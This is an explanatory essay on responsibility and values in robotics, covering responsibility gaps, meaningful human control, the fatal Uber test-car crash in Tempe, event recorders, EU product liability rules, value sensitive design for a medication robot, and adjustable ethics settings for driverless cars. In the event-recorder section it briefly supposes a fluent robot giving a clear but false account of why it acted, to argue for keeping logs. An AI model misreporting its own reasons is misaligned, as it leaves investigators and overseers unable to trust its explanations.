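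Electronic personhood was partly an answer to a problem that the philosopher Andreas Matthias had raised in 2004. He argued that with machines that learn, there may be no person who can fairly answer for a harm. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. A person is fairly to blame for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
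2. A robot that learns will sometimes do harm that neither its developer nor its operator could have foreseen or prevented.
3. The robot is not a fit target for blame, since nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. So for some harms that robots do, nobody is fairly to blame.

Sparrow added that an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias thought society would have to give up these machines or face a gap in responsibility.

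One reply is that a developer who can't predict a particular accident may still know that her robot is unpredictable. If she sells it anyway, she can be to blame for taking that risk, just as the owner of a bad-tempered dog can be to blame for a bite. This closes much of the gap but not all of it, because a developer might test a useful robot carefully, warn everyone honestly and still see it hurt someone in a way that no test would have revealed.

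The premise about learning is also weaker than it looks. Bryson pointed out that people decide how a robot acquires its intelligence. A developer can stop the learning before the sale, as the Andersons did with their medication robot, and test every later update. But a large trained model can behave in ways its makers did not expect, even after it has stopped learning.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. An army could then always name someone responsible. But the officer might be punished for something that was not her fault, which the first premise rules out. Laws that make a company pay without proof of fault have a similar limit. They can compensate the victim, but money may not satisfy someone who wants to know who wronged her.

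*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci in distinguishing four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain to those affected why the harm happened, and in a public accountability gap, nobody answers for it to the public. An active responsibility gap exists before any accident, when nobody sees preventing one as their job.

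### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the demand for "meaningful human control", but they left the phrase rather vague. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control.

One condition, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A delivery robot that keeps to its timetable when a toddler steps in front of it fails this condition, because its owners have good reason to want it to stop.

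The other condition, tracing, is that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. A technician who understands the robot but thinks she has no responsibility for what it does doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a manager who accepts responsibility but doesn't know how the robot works.

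Neither condition requires direct control, so a well-designed robot might satisfy both while nobody is steering it. Both may go unmet if a person approves the robot's decisions every few seconds without time to think. The conditions improve on the European roadmap's sentence about an operator, which left out what the operator had to understand.

Tracking requires the care robot to respond to the relevant reasons, but it doesn't settle whose reasons are relevant. If the robot responds faithfully to the daughter's reasons, it disregards the mother's.

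### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as its operator, with the job of watching the road and taking over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

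| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The car detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The classification kept changing between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognised the danger and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car started to slow down |
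| 0.02 seconds before | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | Vasquez braked |

At just over 40 miles an hour, the car would cover roughly 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. It had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but its software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and discarded its record of where she had been whenever it reclassified her. The software therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

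Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. If a collision was unavoidable when the delay ended, the car was designed to sound a warning and slow gradually instead of braking fully. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The company relied on the operator to compensate for these limits, and a few months earlier it had gone from two operators per car to one.

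Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also cited Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to deal with the complacency that sets in when people supervise automation. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired.

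Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Everyone at Uber had reason to want the car to stop for a person in the road, wherever she was crossing. The car could not respond to that reason, so it failed the tracking condition. Whether it met the tracing condition is harder to judge, because Vasquez knew that she was responsible but may not have known about the one-second delay, and the engineers who knew about it were not in the car.

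An engineer can foresee that people will cross a road in the wrong place, so this case was not the kind of gap Matthias described. Several people could have prevented the death, but the criminal court dealt only with the one nearest to it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this pattern a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with limited control over a system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, she argued, public accounts emphasised human error and played down how the automated system had shaped what the operators knew and could do.

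Vasquez, the operator, got a criminal record and the company faced no charge. This outcome fits Elish's argument well, which is mainly about how blame is divided. Vasquez is an awkward example of an innocent scapegoat, though, because she had working brakes and was paid to watch the road.

The UK-RAS Network applied to such jobs the principle that "ought implies can", that is, people have a duty to do only what they can do. It asked whether drivers can reasonably be expected to take back control after a period of automated driving, and how long they need to understand the situation. It cited an experiment by Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo, who put 76 drivers in a highly reliable assisted car on a test track and then had the car fail to avoid an obstacle. Twenty-one drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, despite instructions about the system's limits. So watching the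 road might not have been enough for Vasquez, although it would surely have helped.

The UK-RAS Network drew the same lesson for ships, where one captain on shore may have to oversee several vessels for the system to be profitable. If the captain can't keep track of them all, the fleet's operator should change the design. The same test is worth applying to any law that requires a human overseer, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.

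### What an event recorder can prove

The NTSB could describe those last seconds because a test car stores a great deal of data, which most robots are not required to do. In 2017, Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should carry an "ethical black box". The recorder in the 2006 roadmap covered only behaviour, but theirs would also store sensor data and the robot's relevant internal states, with timestamps.

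If a care robot dropped a cup of tea, such a log might show that a sensor in its hand had wrongly reported that the patient was holding the cup, or that the remote operator had opened the hand. Either finding would help identify who was responsible, and the first could clear an operator who would otherwise be blamed.

How much an investigator can learn from a log depends on the robot's software. Vanderelst and Winfield's helper robot gave each possible action a score, so a recorder could store all the scores and an investigator could see why the robot chose one action. With a large neural network, a recorder can store the inputs and outputs, but the reason for a misclassification may remain unclear. Araiza-Illan and colleagues explain that the IEEE's transparency standard, P7001, reflects the wish to ask a robot "Why did you do that?" and get a clear and truthful answer. A robot that talks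 fluently could give a clear but false answer, so an investigator would still want the log.

A log cannot establish whether a decision was acceptable. The Tempe data showed that the software waited for one second, but people had to judge whether anyone should have designed it that way. A recorder in the car also could not capture the meetings in which Uber decided to use one operator instead of two. Winfield and Jirotka treated the recorder as one part of an investigation that would also include witness interviews.

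Investigators can also have trouble getting access to the data. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB had to rely on Tesla to convert the car's data into readable form with the company's own software.

### Duties over a robot's life

While a recorder helps after an accident, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in September 2023 to work out who should do what before one. According to the seminar's report, *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues), the participants agreed that the term "responsibility" is ambiguous. Michael Fisher's talk included "the responsibility that our robots have" once they become autonomous. The published roadmap is closer to the tool view, since it describes responsible robotics as really about human responsibility.

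Araiza-Illan and colleagues define accountability as the capacity to trace decisions, actions and changes back to specific people or organisations. They divide a robot's life into five phases:

1. **Design and manufacture.** Designers, developers and integrators (firms that combine parts into a working system) answer for the hazards, the documentation and the choice of cloud services. They also answer for the question of whether anyone should build the robot at all.
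2. **Preparation for deployment.** An independent organisation should check the prototype in seven ways, from looking at it and listening to it to going through its code and risk assessment.
3. **Updates.** Someone has to settle in advance who may change the hardware or software, and whether users may.
4. **Operation.** Every change that affects the working robot's behaviour should be traceable, including changes to software that runs elsewhere.
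5. **Maintenance.** The same applies to changes made during later servicing.

The roadmap's update phase fills a gap in the EPSRC's register. A robot can behave quite differently after its maker changes the software overnight, and the name on a licence doesn't show who made the change. The roadmap covers operation, the stage at which Uber's arrangements failed, in much less detail. It lists many duties for developers but includes little on what an operator must be able to see, know or refuse.

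It does contain one useful calculation for operators. One navigation system might work 99 per cent of the time but never detect its failures, leaving the robot lost without knowing it 1 per cent of the time. Another might work only 90 per cent of the time but detect 99 per cent of its failures, so the robot is lost without knowing it only 0.1 per cent of the time (1 per cent of 10 per cent). The less accurate system is ten times better for safety, although Araiza-Illan and colleagues think that a leading journal or conference would be more likely to publish the more accurate one. A robot that recognises its failures can stop or call for help, which would make the 2006 condition that correct behaviour is "not guaranteed" more concrete. However, a robot using the second system would need help almost a tenth of the time, and somebody would have to be free to give it.

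The roadmap requires a robot with a broad impact to behave in ways that everyone affected has sufficient reason to accept, even when it overrides their interests. It offers no method for finding out which ways of behaving meet this standard. Its authors list arbitrating between conflicting goals and values as an urgent gap, but expect progress only in the long term. They assign this work to policy experts and regulators, with engineers, social scientists, philosophers and citizens in brackets. They also acknowledge that they come mostly from rich Western countries and do not cover the law.

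### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to replace one from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The new directive covers products that go on sale after that date, so robots already on the market by then stay under the old rules.

The directive keeps the principle that a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves negligence. It now explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. When deciding whether a robot is defective, a court must consider the effect of the robot's ability to learn after the sale. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises later from an update it controls, or from its failure to supply a security update. Anyone else who substantially modifies a robot can take on the manufacturer's liability.

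The directive will make it easier for injured people to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep good logs, though the directive does not require a black box. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely.

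One of the defences leaves part of the responsibility gap open. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, unless the member state has excluded that defence. The size of the remaining gap will therefore vary by country.

The kinds of damage that count are also limited. They include death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but a breach of privacy alone is not grounds for a claim. If the care robot told the daughter about the skipped pill, the mother would have to rely on data protection law instead.

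The directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it does little about a careless operator. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring claims based on fault, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Someone harmed by an operator's negligence must still rely on the relevant member state's law.

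## 2012–2026: designing robots around the values of those affected

In value sensitive design, engineers find out what matters to the people a product will affect, then build the product to respect it. Unlike liability law, the method applies before a robot does harm, while engineers can still change the machine. Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed it for computer systems, and philosophers later adapted it for robots. It gives patients, relatives and bystanders a part in the design process, which they did not have in the European roadmap or the Andersons' medication robot.

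Friedman and David Hendry define a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, points out that something can be important to people without being morally valuable. Some people, for example, care about treating other races differently. He therefore wants designers and stakeholders to ask which of the values they collect there is good reason to pursue.

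### Three kinds of investigation

Designers who use the method carry out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. According to *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*, these are not separate stages, and designers may repeat each of them as new data comes in.

In the conceptual investigation, designers list the stakeholders and clarify the values at stake. Direct stakeholders use the technology, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. *Developing Tools to Counteract and Prevent Suicide Bomber Incidents* gives the example of a surveillance system, where the guards who watch the screens are direct stakeholders and the people on camera are indirect ones. In the case of the skipped pill, the mother and the remote operator are direct stakeholders and the visiting care worker is an indirect one. The daughter is a direct stakeholder if the developer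 gives her an app and an indirect one otherwise, so the design partly determines who is in which group.

In the empirical investigation, researchers involve the people affected through interviews, surveys, observation and prototype tests. They might ask older people which missed pills they would want someone to know about, and watch how carers handle medicines now.

In the technical investigation, designers compare how different technologies support or undermine the values. A weight sensor under a pillbox can detect that a pill is still there. A camera can too, but it also records who came into the kitchen.

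According to *The Limitations of User-and Human-Centered Design in an eHealth Context*, the method also distinguishes the designers' own values from the stakeholders' and from those the project openly supports. This is useful because a developer who writes down "low cost" as its own value can't so easily present it as the patient's. The article warns that focusing on values can leave a design team with a rather abstract picture of what people want and a lot of work to turn it into a product.

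### Starting from the practice of care

In *Designing Robots for Care*, van Wynsberghe (2012) adapted the method for robots that take part in the relationship between nurse and patient. Her version starts from a care practice. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* quotes her definition of a care practice as the attitudes, actions and interactions that together bring about care values. Van Wynsberghe, a philosopher, later joined Robbins in arguing against selling artificial moral agents.

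She took four such values from the political theorist Joan Tronto. Attentiveness means noticing that someone needs care, responsibility means taking on the task of meeting the need, and competence means doing it well. Reciprocity concerns the relationship with the person receiving care, whose response shows whether the care is working.

The slides *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design* set out her procedure in three steps:

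1. Describe the current practice and how the four values show in it, with its particular people and place.
2. Describe the type of robot and what it can do.
3. Describe the practice again with the robot in it, and see how the values have changed.

When a patient needs lifting out of bed, the type of robot matters. A machine that lifts her by itself may be stronger and steadier than a nurse, but the nurse may no longer be close enough to notice that the patient is frightened. A nurse wearing a powered suit gets the strength and stays in contact with the patient. The nurse's involvement is part of good care even when the robot is perfectly reliable, and this is a reason for operator control that was missing from the European roadmap.

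A carer who hands a woman her pill also sees whether she looks pale or has eaten. If a robot takes over the reminders, nobody may notice these things, even if she takes every pill. A designer following van Wynsberghe might have the robot prompt a visit or a phone call after several missed doses, so that someone finds out why she missed them.

A designer who starts from existing practice may copy its faults. In an understaffed care home, staff may hurry residents through their medicines, and a robot could be designed to do the same. The four care values guard against this, but an ethicist chose them before anyone spoke to the residents, and they do not include privacy. Attentiveness and responsibility both seem to favour telling somebody about the skipped pill, so the values are weighted against the mother's wish for secrecy.

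In 2016, van Wynsberghe extended the approach to service robots that people use within a care practice. The method has been discussed more than it has been used. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* reports that its authors knew of no empirical study that had followed it. At Delft, Landuyt (2026) set out to apply the method in robotics in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, and described a continuing gap between engineers' concern with efficiency and what care relationships require.

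### From privacy to a rule that engineers can test

An engineer can't build "privacy" until somebody decides what it requires. Van de Poel uses a three-level hierarchy for this. General values are at the top. Norms, in the middle, express what respecting a value means in a particular setting. Design requirements, at the bottom, are specific enough to build. In his early work he used housing for laying hens as an example. The value was animal welfare, one norm was that hens should have enough living space, and the requirement was a minimum area per bird.

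Before moving down the hierarchy, designers have to choose a conception of the value. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of privacy and applies them to a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a time. If privacy is control, users need a way to choose, and later change, who receives their data. Under the third conception, Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, information should flow in ways that suit the setting in which people gave it. Most people find it appropriate for a doctor to have their medical data, but not an employer.

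For the woman's medication robot, the three conceptions could produce these designs:

| Conception | Norm | What the robot records | Who sees it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others should learn as little as possible | Whether today's pill is still in the box | The woman | Until the next dose |
| Control | She decides who knows | Every dose, taken or missed | Anyone she selects | Until she deletes it |
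| Contextual integrity | Medical facts go to those who treat her | Every dose, taken or missed | The woman and her doctor | Until the doctor's next review |

Suppose the developer chooses control, with an exception for danger. With invented time limits, the requirement might read:

> For each dose, the robot stores the time it was due and whether the pill left the box. It stores no sound or images. The woman can see every entry. Her doctor can see a missed dose after four hours, if the doctor has marked that drug as dangerous to miss. Nobody else can see an entry unless the woman has turned on sharing for that person. The robot erases each entry, including all copies, after 30 days.

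A tester can check every sentence. She leaves pills in the box, logs in as the daughter and as the doctor, and notes what each can see. She then sets the clock forward 31 days and searches the robot's memory and the company's backups. If she also logs in as the remote operator, she will probably find a gap, because the operator can see the pillbox through the robot's camera. The developer then has to blur the box or add the operator to the list of people who are allowed to know.

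These tests can't establish that the rule is fair. The exception for dangerous drugs overrides the mother's request to tell nobody, and a developer who started from safety could justify quite a different rule. That developer's norm might be that someone able to help should know about a missed dose, and the requirement might be an alert on the daughter's phone within ten minutes. Van de Poel's hierarchy makes it easier to find where the two developers disagreed.

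Designers can also work up the hierarchy by asking what each requirement is for. For example, the owner of the home robot NEO can refuse a remote session. This serves privacy in the sense of control, but only the owner's privacy. Anyone with access to a robot's settings can examine them this way, even if the manufacturer never wrote down its values.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

Van de Poel recommends testing whether a prototype realises its intended values when people use it as the designers planned. This relies on his distinction between intended, embodied and realised values. Intended values are those designers mean to build in, and realised values are those that come about in practice. A product embodies a value only if its designers aimed at that value and, because of their design, proper use promotes it. A sea dike embodies safety from floods. A bread knife can kill someone,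 but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that.

The distinction helps to locate a fault. If the developer intended privacy but the company's backups keep every entry for a year, the robot doesn't embody privacy and needs a redesign. If the storage works but the woman sticks her password on the fridge, the robot embodies privacy, but she doesn't get it in practice, and a carer could help by explaining the risk. A robot that keeps learning after the sale can also stop embodying a value that its designers built in.

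Designers sometimes have to revise their intentions. People felt that Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, intruded on them even when it was not recording, so its designers needed to consider the privacy of people's personal space as well as their data. A guest may likewise feel that a robot in the corner is intrusive, even with its cameras off.

Van de Poel makes intention a condition for a design to embody a value, so his account deals poorly with values that enter a design by accident. For example, the off switch on the robot seal PARO in practice gives carers more control than the people holding the seal. If nobody intended this, then on his account the seal does not embody a preference for carers' control, and the effect is only an unintended consequence. A company could likewise deny that its care robot embodies a preference for daughters over mothers while every robot it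 sells reports to the daughter, an effect that matters more to the mother than what the company intended.

### The IEEE's two procedures

The IEEE turned similar ideas into procedures for engineers. Its *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), a set of recommendations from a global group of volunteers, proposes a method for designing machines that follow moral and social norms. Developers first identify the norms of the community in which the machine will work. They then build those norms into the machine and evaluate whether it follows them.

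The community might be a hospital ward or a household, so developers don't need to find norms that suit all of humanity. The IEEE's group recognised that norms change and conflict, and that people may expect different behaviour from a robot than from a person. It also wanted evaluators to check whether a system disadvantages particular groups.

This method works best when a community mostly agrees. In a care home where staff report every missed pill, a developer could easily record that as the community's norm, although the residents may only put up with the reporting. The mother and daughter form a community with no shared norm about reporting, and a visiting care worker may not count as a member of their household.

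The IEEE 7000 standard (2021) covers the whole design process. An organisation that follows it describes how and where people will use the system, collects stakeholders' values and ranks them. It then converts the values into "ethical value requirements", treats threats to them as risks that the design must reduce, and keeps records of its decisions. Like value sensitive design, the standard relies on involving the people the system will affect.

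The standard regulates the process and leaves the outcome open. Two companies could both follow it, and one could make a robot that keeps the mother's secret while the other makes one that reports to her daughter. The records would at least let an outsider ask each company why. But standards of this kind can be expensive to buy, which makes them harder for small firms to use and for the public to check.

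### Whose values enter by default

If nobody carries out such a process, the robot's values come largely from whoever happens to be designing it. In *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots*, Cheon and Su investigated what the pioneers of humanoid robotics cared about. They used an oral history collection of more than 90 interviews that others had conducted with roboticists, and selected the 27 people who had worked on at least one humanoid. They coded the interviews separately, then agreed on common themes.

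Cheon and Su found very little about values or ethics in the interviews. The roboticists discussed safety by far the most, and usually meant that a robot should not physically hurt its user. Reliability, transparency and human dignity also came up. Cheon and Su connected this to the interviewees' careers. Most had trained as engineers, and 17 of the 27 had come to robotics by chance or by gradually widening their research. Many were interested in humanoids as a way to study human movement or intelligence.

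The pioneers' silence about ethics is weak evidence that they didn't care about it, as Cheon and Su partly acknowledge. The interviewers wanted a history of the field and asked about childhoods, motives and technical challenges, and someone can care a great deal about privacy without mentioning it when describing his career. The pioneers' emphasis on physical safety is more informative. A team that shared it would test thoroughly whether the medication robot could trap fingers, but might let whichever programmer wrote the notifications decide how missed pills are reported.

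Ethicists later produced a longer list. For *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) first searched for work on social robots in healthcare, education and the home, and narrowed 2,079 records to 43 publications. They then invited 14 European experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology to discuss the results, and six accepted. In two online focus groups of about two hours, the experts identified values in four fictional scenarios and criticised a draft list. ChatGPT had generated the scenarios, and the researchers had removed any references to moral values.

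The final framework groups 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. Many of the topics fall outside physical safety, such as robots that replace human company, mislead users about what they are or record bystanders without consent. Researchers later reused these values in a benchmark for robots run by AI models.

Abbo and colleagues also built a website, the HRI Value Compass, to help researchers find the values relevant to a design. According to its page on control, *Agency*, participants in earlier research rejected physical restraint but accepted repeated reminders to take medicine. Some people worried about robots becoming "bossy". The page gives a designer good reasons to let the woman refuse her pill, but the framework doesn't rank her privacy against her welfare once she refuses.

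The experts shaped the list directly, whereas patients and carers influenced it mainly through the 25 publications that reported empirical studies. Researchers working in North America or Western Europe wrote all 43 publications, and Abbo and colleagues call the perspective Western-centric. A designer in Seoul or Johannesburg could start from the list but would have no reason to assume it was complete.

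A study in Gothenburg let ordinary people make more of the decisions. For *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations*, Markelius (2024) recruited nine people aged 18 to 40, including two from indigenous backgrounds, three queer people and two disabled people. In three individual sessions over two weeks, each participant designed and talked to a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo generated the robot's side of the conversation.

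In the first session, the participants chose the robot's face, voice, gender and personality. The later sessions covered questions that a company would usually settle itself, such as what the terms of service should say, how much control people should have over the robot and who should be responsible if something went wrong. Markelius concluded that designers can reproduce stereotypes and inequalities through the values they embed. She also found that letting users choose can reinforce bias, through their individual preferences about a robot's race or gender. She raised the issue of how people could refuse a robot because of its values, even after they had started using it.

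The participants designed their robots within limits they did not set. Furhat Robotics had decided that a personality should have a slider from "confrontational" to "friendly", and the language model had tendencies from its training that no slider could remove. Each participant designed a separate robot, so they didn't have to agree on anything. The study is a good source of concerns, but it can't show how a group would settle conflicts between those concerns. Markelius does not claim that the nine participants represent anyone else.

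### Who is missing and who prevails

The main objection to value sensitive design is that listing stakeholders' values doesn't show which values should prevail. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* argues that it is unclear who selects the good values, and that the three investigations provide no strategy for handling disagreements. It also cites research that found many projects do not identify their stakeholders accurately. A person missing from the list won't be interviewed either, so her values may be left out without anyone noticing.

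A related complaint is that designers may treat every wish as a value. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* argues that a method built on stakeholders' input does not easily distinguish defensible values from preferences. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* mentions writers who count morning tea and a walk in the woods as values. The complaint is fair, but small wishes can matter morally. If the 84-year-old woman's daily walk is the last thing she does without supervision, a robot that discourages it takes away much of her independence.

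Some critics trace these problems to the method's lack of a moral theory, while others say it assumes too many universal values. Van de Poel replies that designers have to work amid moral disagreement, so the method should not commit to a single theory. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) suggests using several theories as a compromise, because each draws attention to different aspects of a technology. This should produce a fuller list of values, but may also create more conflicts between them.

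Van de Poel's more practical reply is to find out what kind of disagreement the stakeholders have. They may disagree about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, how to understand it or what it requires in a given design. If the mother thinks privacy means secrecy, while her daughter thinks medical facts belong within the family, they disagree about what privacy is, and talking about it may help more than asking each of them to rate its importance.

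He describes several ways to resolve a conflict:

- **Finding a new design.** If the doctor can replace the daily pill with a monthly injection, there may be no missed doses to report.
- **Value dams and flows.** Designers include features that most stakeholders want (flows) and avoid features that some of them strongly oppose (dams). If the mother objects to routine reports and the daughter objects to silence about danger, the robot could report only dangerous omissions. But if the mother objects to any report at all, every possible design meets a strong objection.
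- **Negotiation.** The mother might accept a weekly summary in return for no daily alerts. Van de Poel warns that a compromise can favour powerful stakeholders and neglect those who are less visible. Here the daughter pays for the robot, and nobody may have invited the care worker.
- **Deliberation.** Stakeholders may reach what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which they accept the same requirements for different reasons. The mother could accept the 30-day limit because it protects her privacy, and the daughter because it gives the doctor time to notice a pattern.

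These methods help more than the critics suggest, especially when the disagreement is partly a misunderstanding. But none of them guarantees a decision, and a manufacturer has to ship the robot with some setting. If the stakeholders can't agree, the company or the customer paying for the design will usually choose.

Markelius followed the design justice movement, which doubts that any sample can include every relevant perspective. Researchers in this tradition state who took part and who did not, and limit their claims accordingly. A buyer or regulator can then see who was left out, but those people still have no influence on the robot.

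There is also little evidence that the method produces better products. Van de Poel knows of few good examples in which designers applied such an approach to several values from start to finish and someone systematically evaluated the result. He adds that there are no good methods for confirming that a design embodies the values its makers intended. He therefore prefers "design for privacy" to the more common "privacy by design", which can suggest that the designers have already succeeded.

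## 2014–2026: owners, regulators or the public as the source of a vehicle's moral rules

When stakeholders can't agree on how a robot should behave, the company that makes it usually decides. In 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar argued that the company shouldn't make some of these decisions. His example, in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), was the "tunnel problem". A driverless car with one passenger is approaching a narrow mountain tunnel when a child trips and falls in the road. The car can drive on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger. Millar used the case to ask who has the authority to choose, whereas philosophers had long used such cases to compare moral theories.

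### The designer as an unauthorised proxy

Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, argued from the imagined case of Jane, a heart patient whose implanted defibrillator shocks her heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. While the device is on, it will try to resuscitate her whether or not she still wants that. Switching it off has the same effect as an instruction not to resuscitate. Its setting therefore determines the answer to a moral question about how Jane's life should end.

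When a patient can't speak for herself, doctors turn to a proxy, often a relative, to say what she would want. Anyone who decides for a competent patient without being asked is acting paternalistically. Millar argued that a device's setting acts as a proxy for whoever chose it. If Google's engineers program a car always to protect its passenger, the car acts for Google in the tunnel, although the passenger may believe that he ought to risk his life for a child. Millar thought this would be paternalistic even if the engineers happened to choose what the passenger would have chosen.

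He concluded that designers should explain such choices to users and let them decide. A user can't give informed consent to a default that nobody has explained to her. He accepted that designers can't ask users about everything, and suggested they ask only when the moral stakes are high enough, as doctors do.

The medical comparison has a serious weakness, because a patient who refuses resuscitation gives up her own life, whereas a passenger who tells the car to drive on gives up the child's. The designer's lack of authority over the passenger's life doesn't give the passenger authority over anyone else's. Millar's argument therefore supports a passenger's right to have the car hit the wall much better than a right to have it hit the child. It also fits the care robot better than the car, since the 84-year-old woman who skips her pill mainly endangers herself.

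### What Robohub's readers wanted

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, put the tunnel problem to readers of the website Robohub. According to Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), 64 per cent of respondents wanted the car to drive on and kill the child, and 36 per cent wanted it to swerve and kill them as its passenger. Asked who should decide, 44 per cent chose the passenger, 33 per cent lawmakers and 12 per cent the manufacturer or designer.

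The initiative published the respondents' reasons in Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014), and they are more useful than the percentages. Over half of the reasons for letting passengers decide concerned their freedom to make life-and-death decisions. Others concerned ownership or distrust of the technology. People who preferred lawmakers wanted impartial, democratic or uniform rules. Most of those who chose manufacturers cited their technical expertise, which is a poor reason to let them rank lives, although it does make them worth consulting about what a car can do.

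The poll's 113 respondents, 93 of them men, were readers of a robotics website. They were asked to imagine themselves as the passenger. If they had been asked to imagine being the child's parent, they might have answered quite differently, including about who should decide.

The initiative had already used a survey to shape a robot's behaviour, in a project whose authors included Veruggio and Operto. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes how eight people ranked a delivery robot's options in twelve situations at a lift. A learning program then rewarded the robot for matching their rankings. When the robot carried urgent mail, the respondents preferred it to explain its errand and ask whether the person was in a hurry. Otherwise they wanted it to give way. The result is sensible, but the sample was tiny, and a car has no time to negotiate when a child is in the road.

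### A knob for the passenger

In *The Ethical Knob*, the legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) proposed a control that would let passengers choose between three settings. In altruistic mode the car sacrifices its passengers to save others, in egoistic mode it sacrifices others to save its passengers, and in impartial mode it counts all lives equally and minimises deaths. If the choice is only between different people outside the car, it minimises deaths whatever the setting.

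Real crashes involve probabilities, so they also described a knob that turns continuously. The passenger gives her own life a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets the remaining weight, 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of that person's death:

$$\text{harm of swerving} = x \cdot p_{\text{passenger}} \qquad \text{harm of driving on} = (1-x) \cdot p_{\text{third party}}$$

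It then takes the action with the lower score. Contissa and colleagues gave these examples:

| Weight on passenger | Chance that swerving kills the passenger | Chance that driving on kills the pedestrian | Score for swerving | Score for driving on | Car's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | Drives on |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | Drives on |

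A car programmed to be impartial would swerve every time. In the last row, the car spares its passenger a one-in-ten risk by taking a course that is certain to kill a pedestrian.

The legal case for the knob relies on the defence of necessity, which can excuse a person who harms someone else to escape a grave danger. A driver who stays on course to save her own life may have this defence. A programmer, who is in no danger, may not, and would be choosing in advance which strangers die. The knob returns the choice to someone whose life is at stake. Even if that person avoided punishment, they might have to pay damages, and Contissa and colleagues expected insurers to charge more for selfish settings.

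The defence probably shouldn't carry over so easily. Courts excuse a driver partly because she was afraid and had only a moment to react, but a passenger can set the knob calmly and in advance. Contissa and colleagues also had doubts about extreme settings, and left legislators and courts to decide how much selfishness is acceptable. The philosopher Patrick Lin opposed adjustable settings altogether in *Here's a Terrible Idea: Robot Cars With Adjustable Ethics Settings* (2014). Contissa and colleagues followed him in holding that a manufacturer would share the liability if its knob allowed an illegal choice, so it can't pass all the responsibility to its customers.

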